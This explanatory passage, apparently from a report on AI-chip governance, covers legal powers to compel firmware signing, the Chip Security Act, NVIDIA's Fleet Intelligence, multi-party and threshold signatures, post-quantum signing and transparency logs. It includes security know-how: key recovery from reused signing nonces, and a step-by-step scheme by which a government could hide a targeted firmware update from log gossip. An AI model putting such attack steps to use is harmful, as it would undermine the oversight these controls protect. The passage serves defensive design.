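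British ministers can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a telecommunications operator to build or maintain the ability to help carry out warrants. These can include warrants for "equipment interference", the legal term for official hacking. A notice can also require the operator to remove encryption that it applied itself, and the operator may not reveal the notice without permission. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after press reports that it had received a notice, and would not say whether the reports were true.

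The definition of a telecommunications operator is broad. It would probably cover a company that runs cloud services for British customers, but it might not cover one that only sells accelerators. The warrants are for obtaining communications and other information, so they suit an order to add hidden reporting better than an order to change a licence term. Ministers can send a notice to a foreign company, but British courts cannot enforce an equipment interference notice against a company abroad.

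Of these texts, the older British law on keys addresses signing most clearly. Section 49 of the 2000 Act lets officials demand the key to encrypted information, but not a key that is meant only for generating electronic signatures and has never been used for anything else. This protects signing keys from disclosure, but the Act does not say that a company can refuse to use one when ordered to. A vendor that wants this exemption should keep its firmware signing key separate from any key that encrypts data.

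Chinese law has the widest wording. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep secret what they learn about it, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that support. Huawei published an opinion from the law firm Zhong Lun in 2018 concluding that these laws do not allow the government to make manufacturers install backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the wording matters less than whether a company could refuse in practice, and that a Chinese company could not expect a court to protect it. A 2019 law on cryptography forbids regulators to demand source code from commercial cryptography companies, but it does not change the security agencies' other powers.

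A government's ability to compel a signature depends heavily on where the signing happens. Chinese authorities could put strong pressure on Huawei, whose staff and keys are in China. They could question NVIDIA's Chinese subsidiary, as they did over the H20, but its employees could not produce a signature if the key and everyone able to use it were in California. A Chinese order to exempt certain chips from an American licence rule would also force the vendor to break either Chinese or American law. An auditor should therefore record the country of each keyholder and of anyone who could be told to use the key.

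### What the Chip Security Act would require

The American bill closest to becoming law would add a duty to track chips. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a full text of the Chip Security Act as an addition to the House's annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require covered AI chips going to or moving within a foreign country to have a mechanism for checking whether they have been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", chiefly countries under a US arms embargo. The department would have to recommend suitable mechanisms within 210 days of enactment and propose regulations within 270.

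Periodic audits, attestations by a trusted company and ping-based location checks would qualify, and the department could approve other mechanisms. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies, keep a record of each chip's location and user, and require reports when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be. Violating these requirements would count as a breach of export control law. From the second year on, the department would review whether to demand stronger mechanisms.

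Rehman quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would have required checks "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's text instead ties the duty to what the department recommends in its own report. This gives officials much more freedom, including to rely mostly on audits and leave firmware alone.

The bill does not specify who may sign firmware, who must approve an update or how a vendor should protect its keys. It mentions firmware only as one possible basis for a mechanism and as a field in which the department should consult experts. Chips already abroad would come under the duty only if they moved again, so the bill would not require vendors to update all chips already in use.

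The June text includes the clause on kill switches and geofencing that CAIS Action Fund quotes. That clause limits what the Act requires, but not what a vendor may build. Under a similar clause, the Act does not direct the department to require hardware changes for location checks. Neither clause changes the department's other export powers. The hardware clause may make the firmware signer more important, because a location check without new hardware has to run in software or firmware that somebody can later replace.

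The Act was not law on 4 December 2026. The House had passed its defence bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that in November the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, described a growing consensus for limits on chip exports to China. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the Act to the combined defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed and expected to release the package within days. Congress still had to vote on it, and the negotiated wording may differ from the June text.

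### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November, before the vote, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (newer companies that mainly rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's export control bureau, and it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that the company gave no start date and that CSET, the Georgetown research centre, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify the country except near a border.

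A year earlier, NVIDIA described the same kind of monitoring as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and repeated that its GPUs had no kill switches or backdoors. The main change since then is in NVIDIA's business terms. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had already covered a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

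Fleet Intelligence monitors chips but does not control them. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA, the agent sends data on temperature, power use, errors and configuration to the company's cloud service and makes no changes to the server's settings. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can check this. If a chip turns up in the wrong country or stops reporting, the service does not switch it off. NVIDIA or the government would have to respond by other means, such as an inspection, a prosecution or a refusal to sell more chips.

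An order directed at Fleet Intelligence would therefore most naturally require NVIDIA to disclose what its servers have recorded, which resembles a request to an escrow agent more than an order to sign. To disable chips, the government would need NVIDIA to do more, such as sign firmware with a shutdown function or ship a different agent that could interfere with the server. The agent's read-only design does not limit what NVIDIA can do through firmware, because the firmware is separate and only NVIDIA signs it.

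The service checks firmware through NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares the firmware measurements in each GPU's signed report with reference values that NVIDIA produces when it builds the firmware. The comparison runs daily or on request and should reveal tampering by the customer or an intruder. If a court ordered NVIDIA to sign a special image for one customer, that image would also fail the comparison unless NVIDIA added its measurements to the reference values. NVIDIA controls those values, so a single order could require NVIDIA to do both. The service offers attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so owners of Hopper chips such as the H100 do not get this check.

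## Requiring several signers

A single order to NVIDIA can be enough to obtain firmware that its GPUs will accept, because they require only NVIDIA's signature. A designer can change this by using k-of-n signing, in which the chip accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* named approvers have signed it.

Suppose the accelerator with the three-month licence has five approvers: the vendor, a US regulator, a regulator in an allied country, an independent testing laboratory and an association of data-centre operators. Any three can approve an update. The vendor and the operators might both like to drop the licence check, but they would need a third approver to agree. The US government could direct its own regulator and obtain an order against the vendor, but it would still need one more signature to cut the licence term to two weeks.

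To require several signers, either the chip can count separate signatures or the approvers can use shares of a single key to produce one signature together.

### Counting separate signatures

Here each approver has its own key pair, and the chip stores the five public keys and the number *k*. Petrie and Aarne set out the check in pseudocode, an outline of a program. Its inputs are the firmware file, a list of signatures labelled with their signers' names, the authorised signers' public keys, and *k*. The program works as follows:

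1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the firmware file and starts an empty list of valid signers.
2. It takes the next signature and skips it if the named signer is not authorised or is already on the list of valid signers.
3. It checks the signature against the hash with that signer's public key. If the signature is valid, it adds the signer to the list.
4. It accepts the update once the list has *k* names. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

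Suppose an update needs three approvals and arrives with six signatures. The program counts the laboratory's valid signature as the first approval, then skips a duplicate of it and a signature from an unrecognized signer. The vendor's signature is damaged and fails the check. Valid signatures from the US regulator and the operators bring the count to three, so the program accepts the update.

This pseudocode covers only the counting of signatures, and a real chip needs several other checks. The program does not provide rollback protection or check dates. An approver might sign a file in January and regret it in March, but its signature would still count if two others signed in December. An expiry date would limit this problem. The approvers sign only the hash of the firmware file, so the version number, expiry date and intended chip model must be inside that file. Otherwise, somebody could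 change them without invalidating the signatures.

The program also counts names rather than keys, so if the same public key appeared under two names, its holder could supply two of the three approvals. Whoever prepares the list should check that every key is different. The list, *k* and the counting code need protection too, since a vendor that could replace any of them alone could remove the requirement for three signatures.

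With a low *k*, separate groups could approve incompatible updates. Under a 2-of-5 rule, the vendor and the operators could sign one file as version 12 while the two regulators signed a different one. Any two approving groups have at least 2*k* − *n* members in common, which is at least one member under a 3-of-5 rule. Any shared member would have to sign both files, and its two signatures would be evidence against it.

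In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while changing a setting within an agreed range might take a smaller majority. If the agreed range for the licence term were 60 to 120 days, the smaller majority could shorten the term from 90 days to 75, but a two-week term would need the supermajority. The chip can check whether a number is within a range, but it has no comparable test for whether new code makes only a minor change, so any update containing code should need the supermajority.

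### Sharing one key

With a threshold signature, the chip stores one public key and checks one signature in the ordinary way. The approvers hold shares of the matching secret key, and any *k* of them can sign together without reassembling it.

The method starts from secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. A straight line that has the value 7 at *x* = 0 can be used to share the number 7 among three people so that any two can recover it. If the randomly chosen slope is 3, the line is *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*, and the three shares are *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 13 and *f*(3) = 16. The first and third people can work out the slope as (16 − 10)/2 = 3 and follow the line back to 7 at *x* = 0. One person alone has a single point, and a line through it could have any value at *x* = 0.

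To require *k* people, the curve needs *k* − 1 random coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + … + *a*<sub>*k*−1</sub>*x*<sup>*k*−1</sup>

Real schemes do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that fewer than *k* shares reveal nothing about the secret *s*. Any *k* holders can recover it as a weighted sum of their shares:

*s* = Σ λ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*(*i*)

The weights λ<sub>*i*</sub> depend only on which holders take part. For the first and third holders, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, so the weighted sum is 1.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 16 = 7.

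If the approvers pooled their shares to sign, the machine that combined them would briefly hold the whole key, and an intruder could copy it. FROST, a scheme specified by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, avoids this. It builds on the Schnorr signature, which uses a mathematical group with a fixed element *G*. Multiplying *G* by a secret number *s* to get the public key *Y* = *sG* is easy, but working back from *Y* to *s* is impractical for today's computers. To sign a message *m*, a lone signer picks a random number *r* and computes

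*R* = *rG*, *c* = H(*R*, *Y*, *m*) and *z* = *r* + *cs*.

The signature is the pair (*R*, *z*), and a device accepts it if *zG* = *R* + *cY*. Computing *z* only requires multiplying the secret key by *c* and adding *r*. Since the key is a weighted sum of shares, each approver can compute part of *z*, and somebody can add up the parts.

FROST does this in two rounds of messages, with a coordinator who need not hold a share:

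1. Each participating approver *i* picks two random numbers, *d*<sub>*i*</sub> and *e*<sub>*i*</sub>, and sends the coordinator *D*<sub>*i*</sub> = *d*<sub>*i*</sub>*G* and *E*<sub>*i*</sub> = *e*<sub>*i*</sub>*G*.
2. The coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of these values. Each approver hashes them to get a factor ρ<sub>*i*</sub> for every participant, then computes *R* = Σ(*D*<sub>*i*</sub> + ρ<sub>*i*</sub>*E*<sub>*i*</sub>) and *c*.
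3. Each approver uses its share *s*<sub>*i*</sub> to compute *z*<sub>*i*</sub> = *d*<sub>*i*</sub> + ρ<sub>*i*</sub>*e*<sub>*i*</sub> + λ<sub>*i*</sub>*s*<sub>*i*</sub>*c* and returns the result.
4. The coordinator adds the results to get *z* and publishes (*R*, *z*), an ordinary Schnorr signature.

A coordinator can delay a signature but cannot produce one alone. The factors ρ<sub>*i*</sub> tie each approver's contribution to one message and one group of signers. An earlier draft (2022) from the IETF, which publishes internet standards, says that this technique protects against forgery attacks on older Schnorr threshold schemes. It also warns signers not to derive their random numbers from the message by a fixed rule, because an attacker could then recover the whole key. A lone signer who uses the same *r* twice faces the same danger, because subtracting one signature from the other gives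 *z* − *z′* = (*c* − *c′*)*s*, where everything except *s* is public.

Somebody also has to create the shares. A trusted dealer can generate the key, hand out the shares and promise to delete the original. The dealer sees the complete key, as an escrow agent could have at the Clipper factory. Connolly and colleagues describe this method in an appendix and leave other ways of generating keys out of scope.

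Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each of the five approvers draws its own random curve and privately sends every other approver one point on it. It also publishes values that let the recipients check their points. Each approver then adds the points it received to its own point, and the total is its share. Nobody ever calculates the secret key, which is the sum of the five curves' starting values, but the approvers can compute the public key from the published values. A public key made this way looks just like one from a dealer, so a regulator would need to observe the procedure to know which method the approvers used.

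### Choosing between the two methods

| | Separate signatures | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Stored on the chip | *k* and *n* public keys, or a hash of the list | One public key |
| Sent with each update | *k* signatures | One signature |
| Can outsiders see who signed? | Yes | No |
| What enforces *k*? | The chip | The way the approvers created and guarded the shares |
| Replacing an approver | A signed change to the list on every chip | New shares, with no change to the chips |
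| After an approver leaves | Its key stops counting on chips with the new list | Old shares still work together if *k* holders kept them |

Threshold signatures save only a little space. With Ed25519, a common type of Schnorr signature, five public keys take 160 bytes and three signatures take 192. A chip that is short of fuses can store a hash of the key list instead of the keys themselves, as Caliptra does.

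Being able to see who approved an update matters more. Neither a chip nor a regulator can distinguish a threshold signature made by three approvers from one made by a single person with the whole key. With separate signatures, anyone can see which three approved the update. Petrie and Aarne note that a party can easily prove that it signed an update by showing the signature. Proving that it did not sign is much harder and would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its key.

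Threshold signatures make it easier to replace an approver. The current holders can issue new shares of the same key to a new group, and chips already in use need no update. This is useful when the public key is fixed in fuses. But the same procedure would let three holders quietly pass the entire key to one company, and no chip would detect the change. The security of the new arrangement also depends on former members deleting their old shares, which nobody can verify.

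Separate signatures are therefore the better choice for organisations that do not trust one another, while a threshold signature is more useful inside one organisation. The US regulator, for example, could split its key among five officials in different offices, and the chip would still count the resulting signature as one of the three approvals it needs.

### The chances of capture and deadlock

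A k-of-n rule can fail through capture, where an attacker controls enough approvers to get an update accepted, or through deadlock, where too few approvers are available or willing to sign a needed update.

Let *p* be the chance that an attacker gains control of any one approver, and let *q* be the chance that any one approver fails to sign in time. If approvers fail independently of one another, the binomial formula gives the chance of each outcome:

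P(capture) = Σ<sub>*i*=*k*</sub><sup>*n*</sup> C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>

P(deadlock) = Σ<sub>*i*=*n*−*k*+1</sub><sup>*n*</sup> C(*n*, *i*) *q*<sup>*i*</sup>(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* approvers out of *n*. The second sum starts at *n* − *k* + 1 because that many absences leave fewer than *k* signers.

The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these chances for firmware approvers. Take *p* as 5% and *q* as 10%. A single signer would then suffer capture 5% of the time and deadlock 10% of the time. For a 3-of-5 rule,

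P(capture) = 10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.12%

P(deadlock) = 10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.9%

Both results are much better than with one signer. If all five had to sign, capture would be almost impossible, but the chance of deadlock would be 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%.

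The independence assumption is the weak point. The vendor, the US regulator and the laboratory might all be in the United States, where the government could direct its own agency and seek orders against the other two. Give such a combined order a 2% chance. Under a 3-of-5 rule it would be enough by itself, so

P(capture) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 ≈ 2.1%

This is about 18 times the figure for independent approvers. The table applies the same assumptions to other rules.

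| Rule | Capture, independent approvers | Capture, if one order can bind three | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 23% | 24% | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 0.005% | 41% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Requiring four of the five approvers would reduce the risk from an order, but almost one update in 12 would stall. Choosing a laboratory in a third country would be better. The order would then bind only two approvers, and an attacker would still need one of the other three. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the chance of capture would fall to about 0.4% without causing more updates to stall.

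The 4-of-7 rule does better than 3-of-5 in every column, but only if the two extra approvers are independent. Besides governments, sources of shared failure may include approvers keeping their keys in the same model of security module or using the same cloud provider. Absences can also coincide, especially if two allied governments refuse to sign for the same political reason.

A designer who distrusts these percentages can instead choose how many captured and absent approvers the rule must withstand. To withstand any *f* captured approvers, *k* must be at least *f* + 1. To keep working with any *a* absent, *n* must be at least *k* + *a*. Withstanding two of each therefore requires at least a 3-of-5 rule.

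### Who should approve updates

Petrie and Aarne's proposal is part of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which use a separate processor beside the AI chip to verify or enforce rules. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) say in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could have the power to set those rules.

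For international agreements, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) starts with a small set of major states or blocs, all of which must sign each update. Any of them could block a rule that served only the others' political aims. But a new restriction also needs the consent of the approver least worried about the risk, so that approver in effect sets the level of caution for everyone. Adding approvers tends to make this worse, because a larger group will usually include one that is more tolerant of risk. It also slows agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one approver, which would give them a say without adding many signers.

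Aarne and Petrie's main alternative is a majority or supermajority vote. States could have different numbers of votes, and a large multinational company might negotiate one too. A major state would risk the others combining against it, perhaps by slowing down a type of chip or AI model that it uses more than they do. They might do this over a political dispute, or to force a leading state to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect each major state to insist on enough votes to block an update by itself.

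They put the number of votes needed to block an update at *n* − *k*, but it should be *n* − *k* + 1. Suppose states A and B have three votes each, C, D and E have one each, and an update needs six of the nine. By the first formula, A's three votes would be enough to block it. But if A refuses, the other four states still have six votes and can pass the update. A would need four votes to block it.

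Some states might prefer not to have vetoes, so that a supermajority could stop one country from using its position to escape the rules. Aarne and Petrie think states might agree to this if they were unsure enough which of them would be outvoted. Limits on the content of future rules could also reassure them. But it is hard to write a precise test for whether a rule unfairly disadvantages one state, and even harder to make a chip apply it.

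The right threshold also depends on what the signature does. Aarne and Petrie describe operating licences that a chip would accept from any one of several major states, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused to license it. This protects owners from being singled out, but it would work badly for export controls because any one of those states could keep a smuggled chip running.

The same reasoning applies to the five approvers of the licensed accelerator. Approvers with a reason to loosen the rule should have fewer than *k* votes between them, as the vendor and the operators do. Approvers that one government can direct should also have fewer than *k* votes between them, so the laboratory should be outside the United States. Appointing several people from one institution does not help much. Aarne and Petrie consider splitting a state's votes among independent representatives, but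 they expect the state to make them vote together.

Even a well-chosen group depends on the processor that counts its signatures. For rival blocs that do not trust each other to build it, Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then approve an update through a hidden flaw in its own processor. But either could lock the device by making its processor disagree, so the arrangement has the same weakness as a rule that requires everyone to sign.

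### Approvers who cannot read the code

An approver receives a binary image, which may be millions of bytes of machine code. An approver that can't tell what the code does has little choice but to trust the vendor's description, so its signature shows only that the vendor asked for approval.

If the laboratory and the operators' association sign whatever the vendor sends, anyone who controls the vendor gets three signatures. The chance of capture rises from 0.12% to just over 5%, slightly higher than with the vendor as the only signer. The chip would still count three valid signatures, and the arrangement would look as strong as before.

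To judge independently, an approver needs the source code and a way to check that the binary was built from it. The vendor can provide that check through a reproducible build, which turns the same source code into exactly the same file on any suitable machine. The approver reads the changes since the last version, compiles the code with its own tools, and compares the hash of the resulting file with the hash it has been asked to sign. If a build tool at the vendor had been altered, like the linker used against the games companies, the hashes would not match. A change in the licence term from 90 days to 14 would be visible in the source.

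Vendors are unlikely to publish all the firmware for a leading accelerator. They could let approvers read it in a secure room, or put the governance rule in a small separate program that approvers can read in full. The second option takes less work to review, but approvers must also make sure that no other firmware on the board can override or bypass that program. Even open code may not be enough, because reviewers may miss a subtle weakness in a finished design, as Aarne and Petrie warn. They recommend that designers justify each choice in detail. A similar rule for updates would let an approver refuse to sign any change that the vendor could not explain.

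An approver without these skills might still act as a witness, certifying only that it has seen an update, but it should not count towards *k*.

### Separating the signing roles

The five approvers described so far all do the same job. The Update Framework, a specification for securing software updates, divides the work among several roles so that stealing one key does limited damage. Each role can have several keys and its own threshold. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* lists four required roles, and the table shows how a designer might apply them to a governed chip.

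| Role | What it signs | Use on a governed chip | What a thief with enough of its keys could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and threshold for every role | Decides who may approve firmware | Replace all the signers |
| Targets | The hashes of trusted files | Approves firmware | Approve malicious firmware, though delivering it also takes the next two roles |
| Snapshot | The current version of each targets list | Keeps firmware for the chip's several processors in step | Help to combine old and new files |
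| Timestamp | A short-lived notice of the latest snapshot | Shows that an update is current | Hide newer updates |

The timestamp role has to sign often, so its key is usually kept on a connected server that signs automatically. The Update Framework forbids online keys for any role that devices rely on to decide which files to trust. The root keys are rarely used, so they can stay offline in safes. For the accelerator, four of the five approvers might be needed to change the root list, while three could approve firmware.

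To change the root keys, enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new keys must sign the new list. By signing, the old group consents to the change and the new group proves that it can use its keys. A device that has missed several changes applies them in order, which would help an accelerator that had been stored for two years.

Uptane, which adapts the framework to vehicles, lets one party delegate the signing of particular images to another. A chip vendor could similarly let the maker of a network card sign that card's firmware and nothing else.

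These frameworks assume that the device's owner wants the latest software, but the owner of a governed chip may not. The roles can still limit what each signer can do, though they cannot make an unwilling owner install an update.

### Signatures that last as long as the chip

An accelerator sold in 2027 could still be working in 2035, and its read-only code would still check signatures with the algorithm its designer chose. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out the secret key from the public key in both conventional signature families, RSA and elliptic-curve. FROST's standard versions use elliptic curves, so they have the same weakness. An attacker with such a computer could forge signatures for any chip that still accepted the key, without having recorded any data beforehand.

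*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for moving to algorithms that resist quantum computers. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the final version, published in October, deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030. A new chip that relied only on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography would therefore spend much of its working life using methods that NIST advises against.

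ML-DSA is NIST's main replacement for current signature schemes. Its security rests on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An ML-DSA signature has a similar form to a Schnorr signature, *z* = *y* + *cs*, but here *s* and *y* are long lists of small numbers, and *z* must be small as well. If *z* is too large, publishing it could leak information about the key, so the signer discards that attempt and tries again. The need to keep these numbers small makes the key hard to split among several signers, because the weights that recombine Shamir shares can be enormous, and multiplying by them makes the results too large for ML-DSA.

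One remedy is to hide the large numbers under even larger random noise. According to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), this produces signatures of about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the normal size, which do not fit the standard format. The paper found no earlier method that combined standard-size signatures, a practical success rate and compatibility with the standard when 9 to 32 signers had to take part. It proposes its own method, based on Shamir sharing.

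*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) describes another scheme, which works for any number of parties and produces signatures that an unmodified ML-DSA verifier accepts. One version needs a single round of communication but relies on a secure processor. The other needs two rounds once there is a message to sign and assumes that most of the participants are honest. The paper also proves that in a class of compatible schemes that reveal a sum of the signers' random values, an attacker can recover the key after about 2<sup>30</sup> (roughly a billion) signatures. A vendor that signs 100 releases a year would never come close to that number. But if it signed each installation separately, as Apple does, 10 million chips with monthly updates would reach it in about nine years.

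These threshold schemes are new, and in September and October 2026 NIST was still holding preview talks for its planned call for them. Using three separate signatures avoids this problem, because the chip runs the ordinary ML-DSA check three times. At the highest security level, the three signatures take up 13,881 bytes, which is small enough for most firmware files.

A designer must also consider whether the signature algorithm will remain secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI company's researchers used one of its models to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but a chip maker that had already put HAWK in read-only memory could not have removed it.

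In November, Anthropic published results that also bear on ML-DSA. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, the kind that ML-DSA uses. The algorithm's running time grows much more slowly with the lattice's degree, one measure of its size, than that of earlier attacks. ML-DSA keeps the degree at 256 and gains strength by adding more components. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, concluded that the new attack would take vastly more computation against ML-DSA than the best earlier ones. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version. However, the group expects the attack to improve soon, and it is not yet known whether improvements will threaten the versions in use.

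Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations that already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, but to prepare to change key sizes or algorithms if standards bodies recommend it. He noted that some systems have started using ML-DSA to sign software. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to move to them faster. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the National Security Agency had also just called for a faster transition and for systems that can replace their algorithms.

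The ability to replace cryptographic algorithms is called crypto agility. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) includes hardware and firmware in what needs it. Most of a chip's firmware can be agile, but if the first check is read-only, the designer has to provide any alternative algorithm for it before the chip is manufactured.

CIRG recommends using the highest security level that an application can support and encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. A chip could require both an ML-DSA signature and one from SLH-DSA, a NIST standard whose security depends only on hash functions. A forger would then have to break both schemes. If the chip accepted either signature, the forger would only have to break the weaker scheme.

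Each approver should sign with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. If each used only one, and three of the five used ML-DSA, anyone who broke ML-DSA could forge all three approvals, making a shared algorithm as dangerous as a shared government. At the highest security level, using the more compact form of SLH-DSA, three approvers' double signatures would add about 103 kilobytes to an update. That is little for a firmware file of many megabytes, but the designer would have to leave enough memory for the start-up code to check the signatures.

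## Making every signed update public

Even a well-chosen group of approvers can secretly sign an update it should have refused. Suppose three of the accelerator's five approvers sign an update that exempts one customer's chips from the licence check. The other two approvers and everyone outside the group may never find out.

A designer can also require that chips accept an update only if the public can find out that it exists. The update might still be harmful, and the vendor might keep its code confidential for a while. But people outside the signing group could notice it and ask what it was for.

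A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which every signed update must appear. Its mathematical structure lets outsiders check that an update is in the log and that nobody has altered earlier entries. A list of releases on the vendor's website would not ensure that every signed update is public, because a vendor acting under a secret order would leave the special release off and could rewrite the list later.

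### Merkle trees and their proofs

Most transparency logs use a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one. Take a log with four firmware updates. The operator hashes each entry to get *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>4</sub>, then hashes these in pairs, and finally hashes the two results together:

*h*<sub>12</sub> = H(*h*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>2</sub>), *h*<sub>34</sub> = H(*h*<sub>3</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>4</sub>), root = H(*h*<sub>12</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>34</sub>)

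The operator signs the root and the number of entries together, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint. Changing any of the four entries would change the root.

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. For the third update, the operator supplies *h*<sub>4</sub> and *h*<sub>12</sub>. A chip hashes the update's entry to get *h*<sub>3</sub>, combines that with *h*<sub>4</sub> to get *h*<sub>34</sub>, and then combines *h*<sub>34</sub> with *h*<sub>12</sub> to get the root. If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, the update is in the log. The chip doesn't need the other entries.

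The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. For a log of about a million entries (2<sup>20</sup>), the proof is therefore 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. If a vendor published 100 updates a year, the proof would contain only 10 hashes after a decade.

A consistency proof shows that the log has grown without any change to its earlier entries. If the operator adds four more updates, the new root is

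new root = H(old root ‖ *h*<sub>5678</sub>)

where *h*<sub>5678</sub> combines the four new entries. Anyone who kept the old root can compute the new one from this single hash. If the operator had deleted the third update, there would be no practical way to find a hash that made the calculation work. Logs of less convenient sizes need a few more hashes, but the principle is the same.

The operator could still cheat by keeping two logs, one with the special update for the targeted chip and one without it for everybody else. Each would have valid proofs. In the FOSDEM talk *sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency* (2025), about a log for detecting unauthorised signatures, the speaker stressed that users and the people monitoring a log must see the same log. To check this, somebody has to compare the checkpoints that different parties receive.

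### Why checking afterwards can fail

In some systems, a device accepts a signed file first and compares checkpoints with other parties later, a process called gossip. Ford's 2016 post on Freedom to Tinker explains how a secret, targeted update could escape this check. Applied to an accelerator, the attack would go as follows:

1. A government orders the vendor to sign special firmware for one data centre.
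2. It also orders the log's operator to sign a false checkpoint that includes this firmware, and to show the checkpoint to nobody else.
3. The accelerator finds that the signatures and the inclusion proof are valid, and installs the firmware.
4. The new firmware turns off gossip, or somebody keeps the machine disconnected from the internet.

No outsider sees the false checkpoint. Ford also considered Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates. An attacker could get a browser to accept a forged certificate of the strictest type by compromising or coercing just three parties, a certificate issuer and two log operators. Many issuers and log operators are under US jurisdiction. Similarly, according to 2024 conference slides published by IACR, an association of cryptographers, gossip does not protect against a compromised system.

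An air-gapped data centre has no connection to outside networks, so it is permanently as isolated as an altered iPhone would have been in the FBI's hands. Its owner may also want the attack to succeed, since the update might remove the licence check. For the regulator to learn of such updates, the chip must check that an update has been published before installing it, and the owner must not be able to skip this step.

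### Witness cosigning

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015), which Ford co-wrote, describes a solution. The device holds the vendor's public key and those of a group of independent witnesses. Before releasing an update, the vendor sends it to the witnesses, who record and sign it. The device refuses any update that lacks enough of their signatures. It can check the signatures offline, so isolating the device no longer helps the attacker.

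A witness's signature certifies that the witness has seen the update, not that the update is safe. An attacker with the vendor's key must therefore either control enough witnesses' keys or show the malicious update to at least one honest witness.

With a few witnesses, the vendor can simply attach their separate signatures. For large groups, Syta and colleagues designed a protocol called CoSi, which combines many Schnorr signatures into one. Each witness *i* has its own secret key *s*<sub>*i*</sub> and public key *Y*<sub>*i*</sub> = *s*<sub>*i*</sub>*G*. In the same notation as for FROST, the steps are roughly these:

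1. Each witness picks a random number *r*<sub>*i*</sub> and sends back *R*<sub>*i*</sub> = *r*<sub>*i*</sub>*G*. The vendor adds these values to get *R*.
2. The vendor hashes *R* with the update to get *c*, which it sends to all the witnesses.
3. Each witness returns *z*<sub>*i*</sub> = *r*<sub>*i*</sub> + *cs*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the vendor adds the results to get *z*.
4. The device adds the witnesses' public keys to get *Y* and accepts the combined signature if *zG* = *R* + *cY*.

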